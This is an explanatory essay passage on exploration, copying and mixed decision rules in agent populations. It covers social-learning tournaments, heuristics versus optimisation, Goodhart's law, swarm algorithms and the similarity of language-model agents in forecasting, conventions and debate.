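Models like Rogers's compare only a few rules at a time. *Why Copy Others* (Rendell et al., 2010) tested many more through a computer tournament, which offered a €10,000 prize and received 104 entries. Each simulation had 100 agents and a bandit with 100 options, or "behaviours". Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones. Each payoff could change in any round, with a 1% probability in the first stage.

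In every round, an agent made one of three moves:

- **Innovate** showed it the exact payoff of a random behaviour that it didn't yet know.
- **Observe** showed it what another agent was doing and roughly what that agent earned. Sometimes the observer learned the wrong behaviour.
- **Exploit** used a behaviour it already knew. Only this move earned anything.

Agents had a 2% chance of dying in each round. Those with higher average lifetime payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation. Strategies first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed all together under many conditions.

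The winner was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap. When it learned, it almost always used Observe. It also gave less weight to old information. If an agent learned i rounds ago that a behaviour paid w, and p is the estimated chance of a change per round, then

expected payoff = w × (1 − p)^i + (average payoff of all behaviours) × [1 − (1 − p)^i].

Suppose a behaviour paid 10 when the agent saw it 20 rounds ago, and the average payoff is 2. The estimate is still 8.5 if p = 0.01 but only 3.0 if p = 0.1, so the agent has much more reason to look for another behaviour when p is higher.

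Few people expected copying to do so well. An Observe move used up a turn, just as an Innovate move did, and in 53% of Observe moves in the first stage the agent learned nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour it saw. Copying still won because agents normally use the best behaviour they know, so a copier sees behaviours that others have already chosen over worse ones.

The tournament drew its payoffs from an exponential distribution, which makes the benefit easy to calculate. If the average payoff is 1, Innovate finds a behaviour worth 1 on average. An agent that knows five behaviours and uses the best one displays a behaviour worth

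1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 2.28

on average, if nothing has changed since it learned them. Copying a random agent is therefore more than twice as good as innovating, even if the copier can't see the payoff. In the simulations, strategies that relied on copying still did best when the payoff information was useless. When Rendell et al. removed the filtering, copying did poorly.

The timing of learning also mattered. The successful strategies spent most rounds exploiting and learned when payoffs dropped, which is when old knowledge was most likely to be out of date. A version of discountmachine that could only innovate came last in the final. It could establish itself against the original only if each payoff had at least a 50% chance of changing in every round.

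### What a population of winners earns

Rendell et al. also simulated populations in which every agent used the same strategy, chosen from the tournament's finalists. The higher a strategy had placed in the tournament, the less its agents tended to earn in these populations. When all the finalists played together, agents earned less on average than they did in some populations that used a single lower-ranking strategy. A population that both copies and innovates is therefore open to invasion by agents that only copy, and may earn less as a result.

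Heavy copying didn't always lower payoffs, though. Among the finalists, populations that did more of their learning by copying earned slightly more (a correlation of 0.16), while among weak strategies they earned much less (−0.71). Payoffs depended on how well agents copied as well as how much.

Populations that relied only on copying also explored, through copying errors. In the standard setting, 5% of observations gave the agent a random behaviour instead of the one it had watched. These errors played the same role as the exploration rate μ, and without them, populations that only copied could not keep their payoffs high. Discountmachine still won without copying errors when it competed against other strategies, because those strategies innovated.

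*Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game* (Carr, Raboin and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example of a group without innovators. Every agent is using a behaviour worth 9 when its value drops to 1. Another behaviour has just risen to 8, but nobody can copy it because nobody is using it.

Carr and colleagues then looked for a strategy that was close to the best reply when everyone else used it too. The strategies they found exploited most of the time but switched quickly to innovation after a large change. They are much like critical learning, in that each agent uses a shared rule to decide when to explore.

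### Knowledge that nobody is using

A population can know many more behaviours than it uses. In *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011) measured the difference using the tournament's ten finalists. They counted a behaviour as known if at least one living agent had learned it, and as expressed if at least one agent was using it.

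When copying made up more than about 70% of learning, the agents in a population generally knew all 100 behaviours between them, but most agents used only one or two. The behaviours in use changed quickly, while knowledge sometimes lasted for hundreds of generations. Copying made agents act alike, but it also stored each behaviour in many agents' memories, so the population was less likely to lose it when an agent died.

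Agents that remember other options can return to one when a payoff falls, so heavy copying is less dangerous than it looks from behaviour alone. The copiers in Rogers's model have no such memory, and neither do agents that only follow popularity shares.

The population still needs a supply of new behaviours. In further simulations with 10,000 possible behaviours, populations knew the most when agents did some of their learning for themselves. When agents learned only by copying and made no mistakes, knowledge fell almost to zero. Most of these results are correlations across simulations, so they don't isolate the effect of copying as well as a controlled comparison would. Faster environmental change led agents to use a wider range of behaviours but didn't affect how many they knew.

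A later tournament also allowed agents to improve a behaviour they already knew. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* reports that improved behaviours brought greater rewards, but that improving them was generally not worthwhile. Entries that made improvements only under certain conditions did best while behaviours were still getting better. Once improvement was common, simple copiers thrived. Free-riding therefore affects people who improve known options as well as those who look for new ones.

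### Quotas and shared rewards

The most direct remedy is to fix the number of explorers. In the version of Rogers's model above, keeping half the population as learners raises the average from 7 to 7.6. But learners earn 7 and copiers 8.2, so the learners will want to switch. A designer can assign rules to robots, but people would need compensation. For instance, each copier could pay a learner about 0.6, which would leave everyone with 7.6.

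Someone also has to choose the quota, and the best choice depends on how often the environment changes. When it changes in 10% of rounds, the best quota is just over half. When it changes in 1% of rounds, the best quota is about 17%, which gives an average of 9.0.

Chen, Chie and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Modeling of a Non-Tâtonnement Process for the Scarf Economy*, found that a fixed mix of rules could fail to bring prices to equilibrium. In their simulated economy, agents met in pairs to trade three goods, each using its own estimates of the right prices. Some adjusted their estimates according to their own unsold goods and unmet needs, and others imitated. When agents could switch rules depending on what had worked for them, the economy reached equilibrium in some cases, but only if agents responded to past results with the right strength.

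Sharing rewards removes the reason to switch, provided that agents share the costs too. If all 100 agents pool their rewards and costs, a learner that becomes a copier gains almost nothing. But if they pool only the rewards, each learner bears its full cost of 3 and gets back only a hundredth of the value it adds.

Experiments with people suggest that shared rewards can reduce herding. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) asked people to estimate quantities and paid them for either their own accuracy or their group's. Seeing others' answers made the group's estimates worse, and the effect depended on the type of payment. People paid for their own accuracy moved towards the group's average, which reduced the variety that makes averaging useful. *Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social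 information in unconstrained human groups* (Deffner, Mezey and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit from shared rewards.

### Paying agents to correct the group

Rewards can also protect variety directly. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (2016) analyses groups that predict an outcome from many pieces of information. In a market-style scheme, people who predict correctly share a fixed prize, so each receives more when fewer are right. Most people in the model still relied on a few of the best-known sources, even though the scheme was meant to encourage them to use neglected information. Rare information was useful to the group, but the person who held it benefited too seldom. The paper proposes instead rewarding people for being right when the majority is wrong.

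Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, study a reward based on a similar idea, which they call feedback:

payoff = own opinion × (true outcome − group's prediction).

People with higher opinions earn more when the group's prediction is too low, and people with lower opinions earn more when it is too high. When the prediction is right, everyone gets zero.

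Suppose the outcome is +1 if the sum of two numbers is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each person sees only one of the numbers and gives it as their opinion, and the group predicts the sign of the sum of the opinions. If everyone watches the first number, the group predicts correctly about 75% of the time when both numbers come from the same symmetric distribution. If the numbers are 1 and −2, the true outcome is −1 but the group predicts +1, so the error is −2. Each person's payoff is their opinion times the error, so those watching the first number get 1 × (−2) = −2, while a lone person watching the second gets (−2) × (−2) = 4. Others then start to imitate that person, and once half the group watches each number, the group is always right.

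Paying people for their own accuracy draws everyone to the single most informative factor, so the group loses the rest of the information. Imitation restores the balance in models with feedback, but destroys it in other models.

In a 2025 paper, *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence*, Wang and colleagues studied groups that average their opinions to predict a quantity that depends linearly on many factors. They showed that with feedback, people who merely imitate better-paid neighbours keep their opinions varied. Without anyone organising it, the group ends up performing a linear regression, the standard statistical method for finding how much weight each factor should get.

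The October 2026 paper extends this to votes. The proof follows a measure of error, V, which is zero when the group is always right and gives more weight to mistakes made by large margins. In a very large population,

rate of change of V ≈ −(variance of average payoffs across the population).

So V keeps falling as long as some people earn more than others. For a linear problem with enough variety of strategies, V stops falling only when the group always predicts correctly. In simulations with about 10,000 people, groups came close to perfect accuracy with as many as 100 factors. People in these simulations adopted a random new strategy in 2% of updates.

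A single vote can't solve every problem. Suppose the outcome is +1 when two numbers have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Neither number alone helps predict the outcome, and adding up separate opinions about each can't capture how they interact. Wang and colleagues proved that no reward scheme lets a single vote solve this problem.

The proposed solution is to divide the population into groups that each vote, and let the majority of the groups decide. Under a rule called marginal feedback, people receive the feedback reward only when their opinion could tip their own group's verdict. With 101 groups, accuracy reached 92% to 97% on four problems with two factors. Non-linear problems required both changes, since neither the groups nor the new reward alone did better than chance.

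An intermediate number of groups worked best. People in very small groups had too few strategies to imitate, while a few large groups gave too little variety among the verdicts. Harder problems needed more layers of voting. With six factors, the best accuracy was 57% with two layers, 87% with three and 90% with four. But in deeper structures each person's vote could change the result less often, so people received useful rewards less often and learned more slowly.

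The simulations kept the relation between factors and outcome fixed, so they don't test how well such a group adapts when that relation changes. Someone must also know the true outcome and work out whose opinion could have changed the result of the vote, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real institutions may get this second step wrong. In a bandit, rewarding corrections could benefit an agent that found B had improved, but only after that agent had risked trying B.

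## Is a single utility maximiser really more fragile?

Maintaining a mixed population takes quotas, shared rewards or a way to reward agents for correcting the group. A single agent that works out the best action needs none of these, so to justify these measures the mix has to offer something that such an agent can't.

In a fully specified problem, the mixed population can tie with an optimal agent but can't beat it on average. Suppose the agent knows the possible payoffs, the chance of a swap and the goal, sees everything that the population sees, and controls the same 100 choices per round. It could do exactly what the population would do, so its best plan must do at least as well on average.

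Random choice runs into the same problem. A rule that picks among several plans at random earns, on average,

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … ,

where w₁ is the probability of following the first plan, V₁ is that plan's expected payoff, and so on. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so at least one of the plans does as well alone as the random mixture does.

### Betting on blue

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Lawful Uncertainty*, illustrates this with psychology experiments from the late 1950s and early 1960s. People had to guess the colour of the next card, when 70% of the cards were blue, the rest were red and the order was random. Someone who always guesses blue is right 70% of the time. Most people instead guessed blue about as often as it came up, which psychologists call probability matching. This is right only

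0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

According to *Lawful Uncertainty*, people who earned a nickel for each correct guess over a thousand trials still picked the more common colour only 76% of the time. With 70% blue cards, that gives 604 correct guesses on average, instead of the 700 they would get by always picking blue, and costs them $4.80.

Probability matching is hard to defend as a clever strategy. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) reports that people match even when there is no pattern to find. Once someone describes the strategy of always choosing the likelier option, many of them rate it as better.

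They might still be looking for a pattern, but Yudkowsky points out that they don't have to bet on their hunches to test them. They can make a private guess, bet on blue, and switch only if the private guesses start coming true. This works because they see every card whatever they bet. An agent on A in the running example never sees what B would have paid, so it has to give up some payoff to find out. The card experiments therefore show that randomness is a bad answer to chance, but they don't show that exploring is a waste. (Even worthwhile exploring needn't be random. Trying B in every 20th round gives as much information on average as trying it with a probability of 5%, without the occasional long gap.)

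The argument about averages also assumes that a plan works equally well however often the agent uses it. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can learn to expect rock, and Yudkowsky agrees that unpredictability helps there. It is also false when identical maximisers crowd onto the same server.

So a single optimal maximiser beats the mix of simple rules, and so do many identical maximisers if they share what they see and follow a joint plan. Any case for the mix has to rest on something the ideal problem leaves out.

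### When everyone faces the same weather

A single utility maximiser may be more fragile when a risk hits everybody at once. Imagine a population of animals that live for one year and can breed at one of two sites. Site A yields three offspring per animal in a sunny year and none in a rainy one. Site B yields three in a rainy year and none in a sunny one. Each year has a 70% chance of being sunny. An animal averages more offspring at A, but if they all breed there, the first rainy year wipes them out.

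| Share at A | Growth in a sunny year | Growth in a rainy year | Yearly mean | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 3.0 | × 0 | 2.10 | extinction |
| 90% | × 2.7 | × 0.3 | 1.98 | × 1.40 |
| 70% | × 2.1 | × 0.9 | 1.74 | × 1.63 |
| 50% | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | 1.50 | × 1.50 |

The last two columns differ because each year's growth multiplies the population left by the year before. For the 70/30 split, seven sunny years and three rainy ones multiply the population by 2.1⁷ × 0.9³, or about 131, which is the same as growing 1.63-fold every year.

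Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, use a model of this kind to explain why probability matching might have evolved. If a fraction f of the animals breed at A, p is the chance of sun and each success yields m offspring, the logarithm of long-run growth is

p × log(m·f) + (1 − p) × log(m·(1 − f)).

This is largest when f = p. So the behaviour that loses money on the cards makes a population grow as fast as possible, and animals that behave this way eventually outnumber all the others.

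Exact matching depends on animals at the wrong site having no offspring, though. If they had one each, the best share at A would be 90%, and if they had two each, it would be 100%.

The result also depends on all the animals having the same weather. If each animal had its own independent weather, a large population at A would grow 2.1-fold every year and hardly ever die out, so hedging would only slow its growth. MIT Sloan quotes Ruixun Zhang, who extended the model with Brennan and Lo, as saying that in this case nature has already done the hedging.

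An agent that maximised long-run growth would also choose the 70/30 split, so this result doesn't show that a mixed population beats a maximiser. The animals that all go to A are maximising their average number of offspring instead. Over ten years their expected population is about 1,670 times the original, against 254 times for the split, but the 1,670 figure comes entirely from the 2.8% of cases in which no rainy year occurs. If the aim is survival, average offspring is the wrong goal to give the maximiser, so this argument belongs in the comparison with flawed maximisers.

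Long-run growth is also not always the right goal. Investors call the principle of maximising it the Kelly criterion, and Brennan and Lo cite the economist Paul Samuelson's objection that the criterion suits only investors with one particular attitude to risk.

The model also supports mixed populations less than it seems to. Its winners are identical animals that each choose A with a probability of 70%. Suppose instead that 70% of the animals always breed at A, the other 30% always breed at B, and offspring behave like their parents. The first sunny year leaves no B-breeders, and the next rainy year kills everyone else. Bet-hedging needs animals that do different things, and in this model a single shared rule provides that more reliably than two fixed types.

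In the running example, the swap is a shared shock, but points add up instead of multiplying, and no agent dies after a bad round. Agents on B are useful for what they find out, but bet-hedging gives no further reason to keep them.

### Acting on a wrong model

Real maximisers have to estimate the numbers they act on. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain why a simple rule can then predict better than a sophisticated one. They split the error of a prediction into three parts:

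total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off the predictions are on average, over all the samples the agent might have seen. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted.

Suppose an option succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that averages n tries has no bias, but its estimate has a variance of 0.24/n. An agent that ignores the data and always guesses 50% has a squared bias of 0.01 and no variance. The lazy guess has the smaller expected error until the other agent has seen more than 24 tries. (It is no help in choosing, of course, if the agent makes the same guess about every option.)

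Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. Curves more flexible than that had started to fit chance variation in the sample.

They also review tests on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. One simple method, tallying, counts the clues in favour of each answer and gives them equal weight. Another, take-the-best, goes through the clues in order of reliability and bases its decision on the first one that distinguishes the two schools. Despite its name, it isn't related to repeat-the-best. On average, both predicted better than multiple regression, the standard statistical method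 for weighing several clues, and take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 clues instead of 7.7.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison reduced every clue to yes or no and so discarded information that regression could have used. *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information* (Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig, 2010) reports that regression and take-the-best tied at 76% when they learned from half of each data set and could use the full numbers. Take-the-best's real advantage is with very little data. It beat every other method tested when there were between three and ten examples to learn from, and seven examples were enough for it to reach 74%.

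Simple rules also make assumptions. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a version that accounts for how the clues depend on each other. Take-the-best did better in one artificial environment they built and worse in another. In both cases the difference came mostly from variance.

### The equal-weight portfolio

The best-known test involving money comes from investment. Harry Markowitz's classic method for choosing a portfolio requires estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together. That is 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. An investor who puts the same amount into each asset needs none of these estimates.

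DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared this equal-weight rule with 14 optimising models on seven data sets. None consistently beat it on new data. They calculated that Markowitz's method and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat the rule with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

The paper started a long dispute. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the result on the test's method of estimating future returns by averaging the last few years. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, gives their example from February 2009, when American shares had returned −5.66% over the previous five years and bonds about 3%. A forecast that averaged those five years would have implied that shares would go on losing money forever, which no sensible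 investor would have expected. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios usually won when the forecasts came from longer samples or were merely plausible guesses. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that even modest forecasting ability made optimising worthwhile.

However, Collins describes later work suggesting that most reported improvements over equal weights come from researchers trying many methods on the same data and publishing the ones that worked.

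Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original test with 20 more years of data. Again, no method won on every data set, though more methods won on at least one. The classic method's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, was unstable. On American industry portfolios, the method scored 0.55 with hindsight but only 0.06 on new data, where equal weights scored 0.22. On another data set, it scored 0.42 on new data, compared with 0.19 for equal weights.

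I would not read much more into this than that equal weights are hard to beat when the estimates are bad.

An investor who knows their model is poor, and has no reason to prefer one asset to another, would maximise expected utility by weighting all assets equally. The studies support simple rules over a maximiser that relies on a poor model. They test each simple rule on its own, not in a mixed population.

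A model of other agents can be wrong too. In *Dynamics of strategy distribution in iterated games*, Airiau, Saha and Sen (2004) ran tournaments over 57 two-player games. One strategy was to play a Nash equilibrium, which is a best reply to an opponent who also plays it. Most opponents didn't, and the strategy averaged 2.94 points per game, slightly below three strategies that learned from their opponents' behaviour (2.96 to 2.99). Random play came last with 2.44.

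In another run, 3,000 agents were divided equally among random play, copying the opponent's last move, and choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. One extra agent played the best reply to its opponent's last move, which is maximising with a very crude model. Its strategy eventually took over the population. Other runs ended in a mixture of strategies, so a strategy's success depended on which others were in the population.

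### Pursuing an imperfect goal

A maximiser can also have a good model but a slightly wrong goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A school that wants pupils to learn but rewards teachers for test scores may end up with pupils who are good at tests.

Searching harder can make this worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent looks at n options and takes the one with the highest score. For 99% of options, the score is accurate and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The other 1% are faulty. They score 2 but are worth −1.

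| Options considered | Chance of taking a faulty one | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.27 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | −1.00 |

Some search is better than none, but an agent that considers a thousand options is almost certain to find a faulty one and choose it. Considering more options does harm only when the faults are of this kind. If every score were the true value plus random error, with both following the same bell curve, the chosen option would tend to be worse than its score, but the agent would still gain by considering more options.

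This is a good argument against a powerful maximiser with a flawed goal, but a much weaker one for mixing the three rules, because the agents would all pursue the same score. Once an explorer found a faulty option, agents that repeat the best would keep choosing it because it scores 2, and copiers would follow them. A mix would be safer if its members judged options by different measures with different faults, but that would mean mixing goals rather than rules. A maximiser that knew about the faulty 1% could also protect itself by treating a score of 2 as a warning.

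### The cost of working out the best action

The optimal agent at the start of this section is assumed to use no time or computing power on its calculations. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that chess has a best solution that no person or computer can find by working through all the possibilities. Even a small bandit problem, with two options that each succeed or fail, has about 4.6 million possible records of successes and failures over up to 100 rounds, and a direct calculation has to cover all of them. With ten options, there are about 3 × 10²² records.

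This makes the argument about averages less useful in practice. It shows that some fixed plan is at least as good as a random one, but not which plan. An agent that can't work that out may do best to try things at random. Like random choice, repeat-the-best takes little computation.

A simple rule may take more work than it appears to, because someone has to set it up. Critics of take-the-best have pointed out that ordering nine clues about the populations of 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that the exact order hardly matters compared with knowing whether each clue counts for or against, and ten examples are enough to get this right about 80% of the time.

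Hard problems take too much computation for anyone to build the single optimal agent, so a maximiser that can be built is easier to beat than the theoretical one. But this is a reason to use rules that need little computation, whether or not they are mixed, and one such rule that explores a little may be as good as three.

Simple rules also conflict less with utility maximisation than the word "maximiser" suggests. Jesse Clifton and a co-author note in a forum post that the usual arguments for maximising expected utility concern how an agent behaves, not how it decides. An agent can avoid plans that are certain to leave it worse off without using explicit probabilities. A group of agents following simple rules could in principle avoid such plans too.

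### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The best argument against relying on simple rules is probably in the same post. Many proofs that a learning rule does well in the long run assume that the agent can always try again. Clifton and the co-author object that some choices are traps that leave the agent no second attempt.

Suppose the running example has a third option, C, and any agent that picks it drops out for good. If 100 agents each choose at random in 5% of rounds, and otherwise stay on A or B, about 81 of them will have dropped out by round 100. If five fixed explorers do all the random choosing, the group loses at most those five. This is an advantage of a mixed population over identical agents, though all five will probably be gone within ten rounds, leaving the group with no explorers.

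The advantage disappears if C harms everyone, for example by ruining a fishing ground that all the agents depend on. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the five explorers picks C in the first round. None of the three rules can avoid this, because repeat-the-best and imitate-the-popular learn only from choices that someone has already made, and random choice doesn't learn at all. A maximiser can avoid C before anyone has tried it, but only if its model gives it reason to suspect the danger.

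Past success is also of little use when nobody observes the outcome that matters. Clifton and a co-author, who work on AI safety, give the example of whether a change to an advanced AI system leads to a catastrophe. Researchers have seen only stand-ins for this outcome. Repeating the most successful choice then means repeating the one that scored best on the stand-ins, and copying others only spreads that choice.

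Even when outcomes are visible, a good record is worth following only if whatever caused the earlier successes is still present. Going with one's gut may work well for judging people and badly for picking shares. To tell which kind of problem it faces, an agent needs some view of why a rule worked, and an agent that only repeats the best has no such view. A maximiser does, but it can't justify that view by its track record alone, since it would then need a reason to trust the track record. Clifton and a co-author argue that this reason has to come from principles such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and that it is better to suspend judgement where such principles don't settle the matter.

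## Mixed rules in artificial agents

A programmer can give each agent a fixed rule, so an explorer can't switch to copying even if copying would work better for it. Engineers have done this for decades in programs that search for good solutions to numerical problems, such as finding the wing shape with the least drag.

### Bees and particles

Dervis Karaboga's artificial bee colony, from 2005, comes close to combining all three rules. The program stores a set of solutions, each of them a list of numbers with a quality score, and repeats three steps:

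1. **Employed bees work on known solutions.** Each bee picks one number, x, in its own solution and the matching number, y, in another solution. It tries x + φ × (x − y), where φ is a random number between −1 and 1, and keeps the change only if the quality improves.
2. **Onlookers join good solutions.** An onlooker picks a solution with a probability equal to its share of the total quality, then tries to improve it in the same way.
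3. **Scouts start again.** If a solution hasn't improved after a set number of tries, its bee abandons it and picks a new one at random.

The employed bees repeat the best and the scouts choose at random. The onlookers copy success rather than popularity. If three solutions have qualities of 6, 3 and 1, an onlooker picks them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, however many bees are already working on each. In the weighted voter model of real swarms, the number of bees on a site also affects the choice.

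The particle swarm, which James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced in 1995, gives every agent the same combination of rules. Each agent, or particle, moves through the space of solutions and remembers the best position it has found. In the usual version, its velocity changes in every step:

new velocity = w × old velocity + c₁r₁ × (own best − position) + c₂r₂ × (group's best − position).

The particle then adds this velocity to its position. The w term is momentum, the c₁ term pulls the particle towards its own best position, and the c₂ term pulls it towards the best position that any particle has found. The factors r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Here too, the particles choose what to copy by its success, regardless of its popularity.

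Suppose a particle is at 4 with a velocity of 1, its own best position is 5 and the group's best is 10. With w = 0.7, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5 and both random numbers at 0.5, it moves to 9.95. Without the pull towards the group's best, it would move only to 5.45 and keep searching near its own best.

The random numbers only change the strength of the pulls. If a particle comes to rest on a point that is both its own best and the group's, it never moves again, so a whole swarm can get stuck on a local peak. In 2010, Andries Engelbrecht proposed letting each particle draw its update rule from a pool that included one with no pull towards the group. In one version, particles that stopped improving could draw a new rule. Preliminary tests suggested that this variety could greatly improve how swarms perform.

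### How alike language models are

People who build agents from language models usually write a prompt and let the model choose the actions. If all the agents run on the same model or similar ones, the group may have far fewer independent opinions than members.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions 50 times. The researchers scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions.

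That last comparison makes the models look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, also scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all pairs did, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Without human answers to the same questions, nobody can tell whether people would have varied more. Even so, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river.

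When a group votes or forecasts, it matters more whether its members make the same mistakes than whether they use the same metaphors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match. The training data may have included the answers to some of these questions.

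A standard formula shows how much such correlations cost. If the errors of N forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, their combined forecast is only as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a ρ of about 0.68 between agents running on the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.5. In a simulated prediction market, ten such agents were right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent was right 70.2% of the time. The market's margin of error was 5.2 points, so it may have been no worse than the single agent, but there is no sign that the other nine helped.

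### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled it formally in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they found that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

This can happen even if the shared system is more accurate. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and a coin toss decides which firm picks first. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50% of the time. An algorithm available to both firms does so 60% of the time. When a ranking is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

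| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each firm's chance is 40.0%, down from 40.6% with recruiters. The second firm to pick no longer brings a fresh opinion that could correct the first firm's mistake. The loss is small here and would disappear if the algorithm were slightly more accurate.

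Applicants can suffer too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes work by Bommasani and colleagues on how separate systems that share components can reject the same people.

Using models from several companies may not be enough to prevent shared failures. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. If this holds elsewhere, models that make different errors will become harder to find as models improve.

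### How identical agents reach agreement

Similarity is useful when agents only need to agree. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes similarity that models show by default from similarity they produce in response to incentives. In its coordination games, models made much more similar choices than people did, even when matching brought no reward.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how LLM agents reach a convention. Each group usually had 24 agents, all copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its own last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention a wider group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled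 on one letter by round 15.

All the letters earned the same reward, but groups settled on some far more often than others. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, the group always settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. Groups also developed preferences that their members didn't have at the start. In one test with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time.

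The preference came from how the model reacted to failure. An agent that had failed once with each letter, most recently with M, chose M again 55% of the time. If its most recent failure was with Q, it chose Q again only 15% of the time. As more agents chose M, choosing M succeeded more often, which led still more agents to choose it. So even a careful test of a single agent may not reveal which convention a population will adopt.

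After their first interaction, these agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and dropped a failed one 97.3% of the time, which is almost exactly win-stay lose-shift. With only two letters, though, dropping a failed letter is the same as copying the partner's, so the figures fit either rule.

Most groups kept a convention indefinitely once they had reached it. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the letter. In Llama 3.1 groups, agents could abandon the weaker letter without these additions. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show how different models would settle on a convention together.

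### Discussion and wrong majorities

Agreement can do harm when a question has a correct answer. In a multi-agent debate, models first answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and may revise their own. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this with 23 freely available models in more than 5,500 debates and control runs. Teams of different models overturned a wrong first-round majority more often (63.7% of cases) than teams of copies of one model (42.9%).

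Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% when the models first read one another's answers, then stayed flat through the fifth round. Ferreira and colleagues cite an explanation that treats debate as a martingale, a process that on average stays where it is. Copying in proportion to popularity (θ = 1) has the same property. The martingale explanation fits the later rounds better than the first exchange, when more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

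### Different prompts

The easiest way to make agents differ is to give copies of one model different instructions. Ferreira and colleagues gave each agent a persona, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and chose the personas to be as different as possible. This lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points on commonsense questions and school maths problems. Teams with three almost identical personas did worse, losing 4.2 to 7.3 points across three tests. The personas themselves therefore caused the harm, and making them more varied reduced it somewhat.

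Varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, changed accuracy by less than half a point.

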